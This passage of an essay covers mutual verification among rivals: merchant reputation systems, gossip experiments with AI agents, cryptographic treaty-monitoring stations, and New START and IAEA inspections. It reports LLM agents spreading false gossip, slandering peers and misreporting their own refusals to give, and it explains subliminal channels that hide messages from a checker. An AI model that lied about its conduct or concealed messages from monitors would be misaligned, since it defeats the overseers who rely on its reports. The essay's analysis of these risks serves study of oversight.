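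Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report an invented debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. They assume that the trader can't warn anyone. Traders are protected because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later deal. In the example, giving in is then worth at most 1.8, from cheating the current partner before giving up on honest trade. Refusing loses one deal but preserves future trade worth 7.2, so traders refuse, and a judge who makes the threat only loses a fee. But a trader who believed that the demand would never recur would gladly pay a small bribe to save the deal.

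Bribes from guilty traders are harder to prevent. A trader with a real unpaid judgment could bribe the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner, who had paid for an honest answer, and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this probably the most difficult case and do not solve it.

### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

Historians dispute that the fairs worked like this. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public courts enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, from the 1170s, appointed fair-wardens. By the 1220s the wardens held court throughout each fair and registered merchants' contracts, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Foreign merchants could also use town courts, and some did. The counts earned large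 revenues from the fairs, so they had a strong interest in keeping trade honest.

Exclusion did play a part, but the ruler controlled it and aimed it at whole communities. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every merchant from that city until the victims received compensation.

Ogilvie and Carus (2014) similarly reject the broader view that private judges, guilds and merchant coalitions successfully replaced public enforcement. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Almendares, 2025), a largely theoretical review, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the "law merchant" ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged that merchants at the fairs didn't have to look anyone up, because the organisers controlled who came in and locked up cheats. The fairs are therefore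 poor evidence that traders can check one another without an overseer, although the model still shows what such a system would need.

### Punishment that spreads

Merchants can sometimes manage without a list. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation although its members know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who meets a cheat begins to cheat everybody, without needing to know who cheated first. Each victim's next partner does the same, so the number of cheats roughly doubles each round until trade collapses for everyone, including the original cheat.

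The threat works well in a small group. Suppose four traders meet in random pairs each round, with the payoffs above and δ = 0.9. Staying honest forever is worth 10. If A cheats B, A has a one-in-three chance of meeting B again in the next round and earning nothing. Otherwise A cheats one of the remaining two while B cheats the other, and no honest partners are left. A can expect about 3.7 in total from cheating.

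With 1,000 traders, most of A's partners are still honest for the first ten rounds. By the time the collapse reaches A, it has collected about 12.6 in discounted payoffs, more than it would have earned by being honest.

Mistakes cause trouble too, because the victim of an accident reacts as if it were fraud. If each trader slips once in 10,000 deals, someone in a group of four will slip about once every 2,500 rounds. In a group of 1,000, someone will slip about once every ten rounds, and any slip can bring down the whole market. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori considered such arrangements "brittle".

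Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by contagion whatever the payoffs, and that his version survives small errors. This is another counterexample to the strong claim that mutual checking is impossible without a shared record. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate contagion with large groups, because small ones can usually identify and exclude the offender. But Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) point out in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that players who know only their own encounters can't sustain any cooperation if the population is large relative to their patience.

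### Telling a cheat from a punisher

Kandori also proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules. Clark and colleagues ask how much information such a label must contain. In their model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs and see only each other's records. Records are updated after every encounter, sometimes wrongly. Players drop out at random, and newcomers start with a blank record.

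Some records list only a player's own acts. Clark and colleagues call these first-order records and give eBay as an example, since its users can't find out how a seller's past customers behaved. Second-order records also include what the partner did in the same encounter. Airbnb comes closer to this, because users can look up the feedback that a person's past partners received.

If records also show what each player's partner did, players can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, provided that lives are long and errors are rare. Players begin in good standing, cooperate with others in good standing, and defect against everyone else. A player loses good standing for defecting against a cooperator but not for defecting against a defector, so players can punish without damaging their own records. The scheme is still crude, because a player who cooperates and gets cheated also loses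 good standing.

A bare list of acts doesn't record that distinction. Suppose each "defected" entry reduces a player's future business by K. Players will cooperate with an honest partner only if K is larger than g, the gain from cheating. They will punish a known cheat only if K is smaller than l, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. A bare list can therefore work only if g is less than l. In the merchants' game both are 1, so any K large enough to deter cheating also deters players from punishing cheats, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which players strictly prefer their moves.

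Even if g is less than l, a bare list may not be enough. Clark and colleagues call a dilemma severe if g is at least 1, meaning that cheating an honest partner earns at least twice as much as cooperating. Some players, whom they call supercooperators, must then have records that require them to cooperate with everyone, including known defectors.

Punishing someone adds a "defected" entry to the punisher's own record, and players with enough entries become permanent defectors. In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct, players one entry away from that point cooperate with everyone, because they have the most to lose. Cooperating with cheats seems to reward them, but it means that fewer players become permanent defectors. Others then have fewer defectors to punish, so their records also fill up more slowly.

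There can't be too many supercooperators either. If their share of the population, s, reached 1/(1 + g), newcomers would do better to spend their whole lives exploiting them. There must also be enough of them that p + s(l − g) exceeds g, where p is the share of players who cooperate only with cooperators. For g = 2 and l = 7, supercooperators must make up between a quarter and a third of the population. For g = 2 and l = 5, they would have to make up more than half and less than a third, so cooperation is impossible. In general, cooperation in a severe dilemma requires l to be greater than g + g². These limits apply to equilibria in which no matched pair could both do better by agreeing to play a different equilibrium in their encounter.

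A simple list is enough when players can refuse to deal as a separate move, and refusing leaves both sides with less than honest trade would. Nobody then gains by refusing an honest partner, so the community can penalise cheating and ignore refusals. The five agents that rented computers to one another planned to punish by refusing to trade, so a simple list might be enough for them. It would not be enough if an agent profited from shutting out a competitor, because that agent could pass off an attack as a punishment.

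The judge in the merchants' model avoids this difficulty by recording verdicts instead of acts, so honest traders can cheat someone with an unpaid judgment without getting a judgment of their own. But reaching such verdicts requires information about the context of each act. Clark and colleagues expect reports about a partner's behaviour to be fairly easy to obtain, because they don't affect the reporter's own record. They leave open whether a society can also obtain honest reports of the context.

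### Gossip among AI agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether AI agents could supply each other with this information through gossip. In their main game, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another gains 5. The recipient can't return the favour, because no pair meets again. They prove that if only those two see what happened, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody gives. The proof assumes that other agents can react only to public information, which rules out contagion, so it doesn't show that a small group would necessarily fail without gossip.

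Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient post a message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism, in a permanent log that every agent reads. They show that giving can then be an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/5, the cost of a gift divided by its benefit, although universal refusal is still an equilibrium too. The strategy in their proof has the flaw that Clark and colleagues identified. A donor who refuses to give to a known defector is reported as a defector, so it would do better to give, at a cost of 1, and keep its good reputation. Including the reason for the refusal in the message could fix this.

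The experiment used nine agents running on the same model, each told to care only about its own long-term payoff. Each pair met once, for 36 rounds in total, but in most tests Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely. They tried eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs each. In one variant they replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, and in another they let donors post reports about themselves. The table shows how often donors gave, in per cent.

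| Model | No gossip | Gossip in words | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Gossip and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
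| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |

Gossip raised giving for every model, though results for some varied widely between runs. Self-interest seems to explain much of the change in the stronger reasoning models. When Zhu and colleagues announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, which removes the selfish reason to build a reputation, o4-mini gave only 2 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's thinking mode never gave. GPT-4o mini still gave 96 per cent of the time, so its generosity is weak evidence about mutual checking. Words helped several models more than a 0 or 1, and the signals were much less useful when the agents had not agreed on what they meant.

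Some of the gossip was false. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when that donor had given nothing, and a Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less to the pair. When donors could report on themselves, Qwen agents gave nothing and admitted it only 36 per cent of the time. Lying did not benefit them, because the recipients' reports contradicted their own.

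Liars could do more damage in a real market, where a merchant might win customers by slandering a rival. A recipient in this game gains nothing by slandering a donor. Each gift also has only one independent witness, and no judge investigates an accusation before it enters the log. If one report in 20 were a false accusation, an honest donor would have only a 36 per cent chance of keeping a clean record through 20 gifts, and a community that never forgave a bad report would by then have shut out most of its honest members.

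## Seismic sensors for a nuclear test ban

The merchants' judge and the gossiping agents had to rely on testimony. Two rival states that agree to stop nuclear tests can use seismometers instead, because an underground explosion shakes the ground. But a seismometer near a possible test site has to be on the territory of the state under suspicion. Arms-control specialists call that state the host, and the state or body that checks it the monitor.

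In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began designing seismic stations to be placed in the Soviet Union under a proposed test ban. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes similar Soviet stations on American soil. The monitoring country feared that the host country would replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. The host country feared that the station would send home spying data along with the seismic data. If the monitoring country announced a violation, other governments would need a way to tell whether its evidence was real.

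The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for nearly two decades. According to *Gus Simmons* in Sandia Lab News, he had earlier worked on satellites that detect nuclear explosions and led the group that built the first electromechanical locks to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* recounts the designs he and his colleagues went through.

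### Four ways to send one reading

Suppose a station has to send the message "station 7, message 41, magnitude 4.6", and the host wants the monitor to read "magnitude 2.1".

The usual military method at the time was to encrypt the whole message with a key that only the sender and receiver knew. A host without the key can't forge a message that decrypts into anything sensible, but it also can't read the real one, so it can't tell whether the station is reporting a tremor or the position of a nearby radar. Simmons thought the test ban was the first application to need authentication without secrecy.

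In 1972 Simmons, Stewart and Stokes found a compromise. The station sends the reading in plain text, followed by a short code that it calculates from the entire message with a secret key, for example "magnitude 4.6, 8305". The host can read the magnitude, but to change it to 2.1 it would need the matching code. A guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and real codes are long enough to make guessing impractical.

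The host still can't tell at first whether 8305 is a genuine code or a secret message, so the monitor hands over the key afterwards and the host repeats the calculation. To cheat, the monitor would have to find a key that turns this reading into the code it wanted to send, which is as hard as the problem the host would have to solve to forge a code. If the station uses a new key for each block of data, the host waits little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link. But once both sides have the key, either can attach a valid code to any reading, so the code can't prove to anyone else that a reading is genuine.

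Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly a few years later, removed the wait. It uses one key to sign a message and another to check it, and nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from the checking key. The United States would keep its signing key secret inside a station that destroys the key if anyone tampers with it. The United States would give the checking key to the Soviet Union, and perhaps to other states, so Soviet officials could check every message before it left the country.

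However, the monitor made the signing key, so it can still forge a record, for example by signing "magnitude 4.6" on a day when nothing happened. The host can therefore dismiss real evidence as an American fake, which is a serious problem if the monitor wants to convince the United Nations. It hardly matters if the monitor plans to respond on its own, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after what Simmons describes as a Soviet violation of a moratorium.

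Sandia considered building a single key out of secret contributions from every party. The parties would have had to trust the machine that used the combined key, so Simmons and his colleagues chose a chain of separate devices instead. The host, the monitor and a third party each build their own signing device, which can use a different type of cryptography from the others, and keep its key secret. The reading passes through all three devices in the station, and each adds its own layer. Every party receives all three checking keys.

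The host now needs the signing keys of the monitor and the third party to forge "magnitude 2.1", and the monitor needs those of the host and the third party to forge "magnitude 4.6". The host also can't disown a message by publishing its own key and claiming that anyone could have used it, because a forger would still need the other two keys.

| Design | Can the host check for extra data? | Who can forge the reading? | Can outsiders judge a dispute? |
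|---|---|---|---|
| Fully encrypted message | No | Monitor | No |
| Plain reading with a code | After a delay | Monitor; host too, once it has the key | No |
| One public-key signature | Yes | Monitor | No |
| Three chained signatures | Yes | Only all three parties together | Yes |

If the host and the third party conspire, they can both publish their keys. The monitor could then have forged any message by itself, so outsiders have no reason to believe the monitor. But the monitor still knows which messages are real, because nobody else has its key. So the monitor's worst outcome under the chain is the normal situation under a single signature.

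In his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons called the chain a complete technical solution. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied. This is encouraging for agents with different owners, since it shows they could write a common record without first agreeing on someone to write it.

The claim of completeness assumes, as the same paper states, that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data. A signed reading is worthless if someone has altered the sensor that produced it. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, point out that the host needs to inspect the monitor's equipment for safety and for leaks of sensitive information, and may do so with no inspector present, which gives it an ideal opportunity to tamper. Their method looks for changes in how a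 device responds to many varied inputs. The publication list in LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* includes a January 2026 follow-up on gamma spectrometers, which measure radiation.

Signatures also can't stop the host from cutting the cable, but they can make the cut obvious. In a sensor protocol that Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described, each message is numbered one higher than the last, so a receiver that gets messages 40 and 42 knows that 41 is missing. Simmons's chain thus meets most of the definition of an uncontrolled record. No party can alter or forge the data alone, but the host can still withhold them.

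### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also discovered what he called the subliminal channel, a way for the monitor to cheat that the host can't see even when it checks every message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) begins with a station that secretly has two signing keys, both matching the one checking key the host knows. The station signs with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The host finds only a valid signature and the correct reading, so it lets the message through. The monitor knows both signing keys, so it can tell which one the station used.

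Some ordinary signature methods have room for much more than one bit. Simmons used one by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, which works as follows with very small numbers. The signer has a secret number, 3. It publishes 10, which is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. To sign a reading m, it picks a fresh random number r that shares no factor with 22, and calculates two numbers:

- x is the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23.
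- y is the number below 22 for which 3x + ry leaves the same remainder as m when divided by 22.

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by confirming that 10ˣ × xʸ and 5ᵐ leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

Suppose the reading is 8. With r = 7 the signature is (17, 19), and with r = 9 it is (11, 7). Both pass the check, since both sides of the equation leave a remainder of 16. The host expects signatures to vary, because r is supposed to be random. But a monitor that knows the secret number 3 can solve the second equation for r. If the station chose r deliberately, it has sent a message that the host cannot detect or read.

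The trick works only if a reading can have several valid signatures. In the method above, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons (1998) says in *The history of subliminal channels* that the first channels could carry only a couple of bits, but that by the time he wrote, one signature of the most popular kinds might carry a couple of hundred.

Simmons traces the discovery to a different arms-control problem, in which the United States was the host. In 1978, he says, it was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would send a signed reply that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

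ScienceBlogs gives a longer version based on a book chapter by Simmons. Trucks would constantly move 100 missiles, or dummies, between the silos. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" and sign the answer with a module built by the Soviet Union. Simmons realised that the module could secretly encode the silo's location in its signature. Ten bits can number 1,000 silos, so even one hidden bit per reply could reveal a location in ten replies. The National Security Agency, which had helped design the system, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent.

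Parts of this story are doubtful, though the mathematics of hidden channels does not depend on what happened in 1978. One reader of the blog objected that the SALT II treaty, which the blog gives as background, did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles, and the blog suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the MX missile. The blog's writer could not work out from Simmons's chapter how the original attack worked. Simmons wrote the chapter about 20 years after the event and based its illustrations on notes he no longer understood. The United States never used the moving-missile scheme, which Simmons says was too expensive.

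In the year Simmons announced a complete solution, Desmedt (1988) wrote in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* that subliminal channels had left the treaty problem unsolved. Desmedt seems to be right about any signature that leaves the monitor's device a free choice. A chain of three signatures prevents forgery, but it doesn't stop one of the devices from hiding a message in its own layer.

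Desmedt's remedy is to have the host help make each signature. The station first commits to a sealed random number. The host then sends its own random number, and the station must use the product of the two. Because the station fixed its number before seeing the host's, it can't choose the product to encode a hidden message. Desmedt considered this method less practical than another, in which the monitor questions the station while the host scrambles both questions and answers. But the second method convinces only the monitor, and only at the time, so it doesn't provide the evidence for third parties that Simmons had worked to obtain. Neither method prevents a station from signalling through tiny changes in the timing of its transmissions, which needs a separate defence.

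### The network that states built

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 involves far more than two states. It provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, according to SLDinfo's *CTBT Verification Issues* (2012). Of these, 170 are seismic, 11 detect sound waves in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 detect radioactive substances. Fifty of the seismic stations operate continuously, and the other 120 supply data when the International Data Centre in Vienna requests it.

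A secret key shared among so many states would have let each of them forge what it could check. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for this reason among many-nation systems, and advised using them at all critical stations. The network adopted them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the process:

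1. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders. Seismic stations report the state of the switch along with their data.
2. A security device at the station creates the signing key, and the station signs each frame of data.
3. The centre in Vienna and the national data centres of member states obtain the station's checking key from a common directory and test the signature themselves.
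4. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect events.
5. Analysts also compare the station's signals with its normal background and with the rest of the network.

This is simpler than Simmons's chain because the station's single signature replaces three separate ones. The last step partly compensates for having fewer signatures. An explosion sends waves through the whole Earth, so if a host forged its own station's data to show no explosion, the data would contradict records from stations in other countries. The data are also a shared record among the members. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* cites them as an example of information that an international body gives to its member states, rather than publishing it or keeping it to itself.

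The system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of the stations, so it could not alter or withhold the evidence. That evidence made the tests undeniable, but North Korea kept testing for 11 years despite the sanctions that the United Nations Security Council imposed after each test.

A country that hosts stations can switch them off. In August 2019, after an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia released radiation, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary. Two of the stations were working again within two weeks. Seismic waves from a large explosion would still have reached instruments abroad, but the spread of radioactive particles depends on the wind, and the nearest stations may be the only ones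 that collect enough to identify the source.

Other states could do little about the silence. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once it is in force, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged that it was not on track to enter into force. The next section describes two other arms-control records that were interrupted for longer.

### Recording what a data centre does

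An agreement to limit the computing that goes into training an AI model would raise Sandia's problem again, this time with the monitor's instruments inside the host's data centres. Suppose that two rival states agree on such a limit and adapt Simmons's chain to verify it:

1. Each state declares its large computing clusters and the number of AI chips in each, and inspectors count the chips. Nuclear inspections start in a similar way, with states reporting the amount and location of their nuclear material.
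2. Technicians install sealed recorders on the cables that connect the chips. Once a minute, each recorder calculates a fingerprint of the data that passed through. A fingerprint is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data, but from which nobody can reconstruct them.
3. The fingerprint, the time and a message number pass through three signing devices, which belong to the host, the monitor and a third party. All three receive the result.
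4. The host stores the underlying data on its own premises, together with a description of each computing job.
5. Inspectors choose some minutes at random. The host has to produce data that match the fingerprints, then repeat that part of the job on a machine that both sides have examined, to show that it was what the host had described.

Inspectors don't need to make many checks. If the host falsely described one minute in every 100, inspectors who checked 300 minutes chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false description.

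The chain solves the same problems that arose in the borehole. The host can't rewrite its history after a fingerprint has gone out, the monitor can't invent a violation, and the third party can judge between them. Because the fingerprints reveal so little, the parties could post them in a public append-only log, which a later section explains.

Hidden channels are a greater danger here than in a seismic station, because the recorder has access to trade secrets and possibly military ones. If the monitor's device could hide 200 bits in each signature and signed once a minute, it could leak 36,000 bytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 76,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than two minutes. The host would therefore want Desmedt's remedy, or a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message.

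The inspections in the last step expose more than the fingerprints do. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) faced a similar conflict in monitoring nuclear warheads. They were developing a "Red Box" to confirm that data come from authentic equipment and sign them before the host reviews them. The host could then remove sensitive parts without making the monitor doubt the rest. In a data centre, however, inspectors might need those sensitive parts to tell a permitted job from a forbidden one.

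Coverage is the hardest problem, because a computation in an undeclared building produces nothing comparable to the seismic waves that an undeclared nuclear test sends to seismometers in other countries. The monitor would have to look for hidden clusters by other means, such as records of chip sales and electricity use, and the host or its companies may control some of those records. The host could also unplug the recorders. The monitor would notice this within a minute from the missing message numbers, so the states would need to agree in advance how long a gap they will tolerate and what they will do if a gap lasts longer.

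## Two arms-control records that stopped

Two of the Russian radiation stations that stopped sending data in 2019 were working again within two weeks. Since then, two larger arms-control records have stopped for years, and they show how well states can check each other after a record stops.

The first record comes from New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It was close to pure mutual checking, since each side inspected the other and no court or higher authority stood above them. The second concerns Iran, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Iran doesn't inspect anyone in return, but the case is about tracking nuclear material, which is much harder to count than missiles.

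### How New START counted warheads

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A missile is large and sits in a silo, on a heavy vehicle or in a submarine. Its warheads are hidden under its nose cone, and one missile can carry several, so the warhead limit was harder to check.

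Each side told the other twice a year how many warheads it had on deployed missiles, in total and at each base. Between these updates, it notified the other whenever a missile, launcher or bomber changed location or status. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so the other side could follow individual weapons from one notification to the next. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots.

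Suppose Russia's September data list 30 missiles at one base, each with three warheads, or 90 in all. In November, Russia notifies the United States that missile 114 has left for a depot. When American inspectors arrive in December, Russian officers give them a list of the 29 remaining missiles and the number of warheads on each, which should add up to 87. The inspectors choose one missile. The Russians open its nose section, and the inspectors count the warheads, which may be under covers that hide their design. A fourth warhead would prove the list false. If other inspectors couldn't find missile 114 at the depot, they would know the notification was false.

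Inspectors who count the warheads on one missile learn little about the other 28, but the host doesn't know in advance which one they will choose. If a country with 500 deployed missiles put one undeclared warhead on each of 100 of them, inspectors who counted the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles in a year would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one extra. If the country cheated on only ten missiles, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. Even at its best, then, the system was good at catching only large violations.

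By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and made 328 inspections. Almost all the inspections took place in the nine years before March 2020. The two sides together were allowed 36 a year, so they made nearly every inspection permitted in that period. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Quincy Institute.

The record left some weapons out by design. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath*, its analysis of the treaty's end, that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers alone. The treaty also didn't cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many, or new Russian systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

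### How the exchanges ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both sides agreed to the pause, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes, but inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia blocked them, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission that handled treaty disputes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). The United States first declared Russia in violation in January 2023.

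The following month President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. His conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms-control talks. Putin said that Russia would still respect the treaty's limits.

According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own twice-yearly data from March, then its notifications from June. This penalty was proportionate and deprived Russia of the same kind of information that Russia was withholding, but it also further damaged the shared record.

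In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year after it expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new and better treaty, and six days later Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that by late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun.

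### What each side could still see

The two countries could still observe each other after 2023 using what arms-control specialists call "national technical means", the satellites, radars and other instruments that a state operates itself. Satellites can photograph silos, submarine bases and bombers. If they show a submarine going into long-term maintenance, an observer can infer that its missiles are no longer deployed. Russia could also learn a good deal from American openness. For example, the Federation of American Scientists, a private group, can report that each of the 400 deployed American land-based missiles carries a single warhead.

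But satellites can't show how many warheads are under a nose cone, and this affected the State Department's confidence in its yearly findings. In January 2023, almost three years after the last inspection but with Russian data still arriving, the department judged that Russia had probably been below 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the department considered any excess earlier in 2022 too small to matter militarily. In its report on 2023, the department found no material breach of the limits.

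In its report on 2024, the State Department could no longer say whether Russia had complied all year, or give details of Russian reductions. One reason was that Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in its last update, so two more would have put it over the limit of 1,550. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought it had probably stayed close to 1,550 warheads for most of the year and might at times have gone slightly over.

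According to the Federation of American Scientists, the suspicion of a small excess came from national technical means, and the federation presents this as a sign of how capable they are. But in 12 months those means did not show whether the excess was real. The State Department concedes that inspections would also have left some uncertainty about the exact number, which is consistent with the 18 per cent chance in the example above.

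For almost three years, two hostile states judged each other's conduct without a current shared record, and as far as anyone can tell both stayed at or near the limits. This is evidence against the strong claim that agents can't keep each other in check without such a record. I would not put much weight on it, because three years is a short time and the observers started with 12 years of data on where the weapons were and how many warheads each type usually carried. The two countries may also have had little wish to cheat, since both had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits.

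The uncertainty has grown since the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. An American planner who assumes the worst must allow for about 2,200 Russian warheads on missiles, even if the true number is still near 1,550. Russian planners must make a similar allowance, since American submarines alone could realistically take another 400 to 500. Loading them would take many months because each submarine has to return to port. The treaty also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from those satellites, and these bans ended when it expired.

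Since neither country is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon, one of the federation's analysts and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed "cooperative technical means", under which states would agree to let each other count launchers and bombers by satellite. These are easy to see in satellite images, but states would still have to infer how many warheads each missile carries.

### Scales, seals and cameras

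Uranium is much easier to hide than a missile. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges raise that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

The IAEA tracks this material much as an auditor tracks money. If a store starts the month with 400 kilograms, receives 35 and sends out 10, it should hold 425. Inspectors weigh the containers and test samples to check whether it does. A difference of a few hundred grams may be measurement error, but one of 20 kilograms needs an explanation.

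Inspectors can't weigh everything all the time, so they seal containers after measuring them. A seal is easy to cut but hard to replace without leaving signs. If it is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record doors, equipment and workshops between visits, and can authenticate their pictures much as seismic stations authenticate their readings.

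Together, these methods give inspectors "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment have been. Each measurement depends on the ones before it. If a canister's seal is broken, its contents are unknown until someone measures them again, and the new measurement can't show what was removed in the meantime.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

In a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and agreed to some of the closest monitoring the IAEA had ever carried out. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) lists daily access to enrichment plants and constant surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

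In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. Many cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings, which were evidence about its own conduct, and would not let the IAEA see them unless the United States lifted sanctions. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned in a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group that the agency was losing confidence in its ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. By June 2022 Iran had removed all the surveillance equipment that the 2015 agreement had added.

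Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure uranium under an older agreement, so they had lost track of the centrifuges but not of the declared uranium. This lasted until June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States later joined the bombing. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's working enrichment plants, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

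The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. By mid-November, inspectors had missed 17 months of checks.

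Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A preliminary deal in June raised hopes of wider access. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the deal required wider access, while Iran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. In November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

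Each side blames the other for the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect its confidential data.

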